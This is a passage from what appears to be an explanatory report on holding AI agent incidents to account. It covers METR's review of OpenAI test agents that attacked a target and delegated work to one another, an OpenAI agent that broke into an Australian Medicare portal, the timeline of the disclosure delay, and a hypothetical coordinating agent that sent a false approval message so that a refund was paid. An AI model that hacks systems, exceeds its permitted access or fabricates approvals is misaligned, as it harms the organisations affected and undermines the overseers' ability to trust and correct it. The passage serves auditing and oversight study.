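No chain of delegation leads from the attack back to a person who asked for it. The test instructions required each agent to use one specified method, and the agents then gave each other further work. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Nian and colleagues suggest that in such cases an auditor should reconstruct a network of interactions rather than a single chain. The network would show who influenced whom, but someone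 would still have to decide which links mattered.

METR did not try to assign blame. The agreed questions covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs. Some of the facts are still relevant to responsibility. Heavy activity by agents caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI paused a number of tests while it dealt with the underlying weakness. It approved a restart on 7 July, and the attack took place within the week. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say OpenAI did not notice until well after others had contained the threat.

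OpenAI developed the models, ran the harness and deployed the agents, so it can't pass responsibility from one of these roles to another. This makes the case simpler than most commercial ones. A commercial refund agent, for example, may have a different company in each role.

The terms of access also limit the findings. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says it disclosed every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no fee, but it admits that some of its editorial judgements reflected a worry that companies might stop inviting outside investigators. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, METR wants full investigations to also examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. That could take weeks or months.

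### The Medicare breach

Another incident from the same summer shows that a company can have the evidence long before anyone reads it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

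Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The dates below are Australian.

| Interval | Length | Reason in the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Breach on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record of it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed past runs |
| Internal record to OpenAI's email on 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI wanted to finish investigating first |
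| Email to first reading on 11 September | About 35 hours | The agency checked that inbox once a day |
| First reading to confirmation on 15 September | 4 days | A weekend, then technical checks |

The longest interval came before anyone at OpenAI is known to have noticed the breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that summarises OpenAI's account and press reports, the company found it while re-examining earlier activity after the Hugging Face incident. Information Age reports that this review covered billions of runs. The records had presumably existed since June, but nobody had searched them for the breach. The public record doesn't show whether any alarm went off at the time, or what day a reviewer first saw the breach.

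OpenAI chose to wait during the second interval. It says that it wanted to send the agencies full details, and concedes that it should have told them earlier what it had found so far. A short message on 12 August with the name of the portal and the date of the breach would have reached the government four weeks earlier, and it could have listed what OpenAI did not yet know. OpenAI also wrote to a general inbox for tip-offs from the public, as Gibson (2026) notes in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, but this accounted for less than two days of the nearly three-month delay.

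The often-quoted delay of 84 days is one day too long because it mixes two countries' dates. It runs from 18 June, the date of the breach in the United States, to 10 September, the date of the email in Australia. The delay was 83 days in either country's dates. One day hardly matters here, but mixing dates in the same way could make an approval appear to come after the payment it authorised.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that the company's chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that it had introduced measures to prevent a repeat. The logs made it possible to find the breach, but getting someone to account for it required an inquiry with the standing to ask questions.

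### What investigators can recover without logs

When a log is missing, the investigator turns to records that other systems kept. If Marsh's company lost both agents' sessions, the ledger would still show the $450 payment, and the settings history would show the new limit. But the coordinating agent's false message would be lost, so the investigator could not reach the finding about that agent.

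Text can lose the labels that show which agent wrote it, such as when someone pastes several agents' work into one document. Implicit execution tracing is a method for estimating which agent wrote each part. While each agent writes, the software slightly shifts its choice of words in a pattern that depends on a secret key. Someone with the keys can later look for these patterns in the text.

Nian and colleagues use the method as evidence that investigators can recover some information about responsibility without ordinary logs. In the settings evaluated, it attributed tokens, which are words or pieces of words, to the right agent with an accuracy of 0.818 to 0.867. At that rate, it would attribute about 13 to 18 tokens to the wrong agent in a 100-token message that two agents wrote together. This is accurate enough to show roughly who wrote each paragraph, but a statement like "Helen has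 approved this" is only a few tokens long, and the method could attribute those tokens to the wrong agent.

Naming the agent as a whole was much harder. With all identifiers removed, agent-level attribution was right only about 21% to 24% of the time, no better than a random guess in a team of four agents. The two results come from different tasks, so the higher one doesn't show that the responsible agent can be identified.

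Even if it were more accurate, this method could not replace logging. The company has to build the patterns in before the agents write anything, so the method requires as much foresight as logging does. The patterns also exist only in text, so they can't show when the refund agent paid C-031, what the approval limit was, whether Marsh clicked "allow" or whether the money arrived. For the $450 refund, the method could at most suggest that the coordinating agent wrote the false message, and only if somebody had kept a copy of it.
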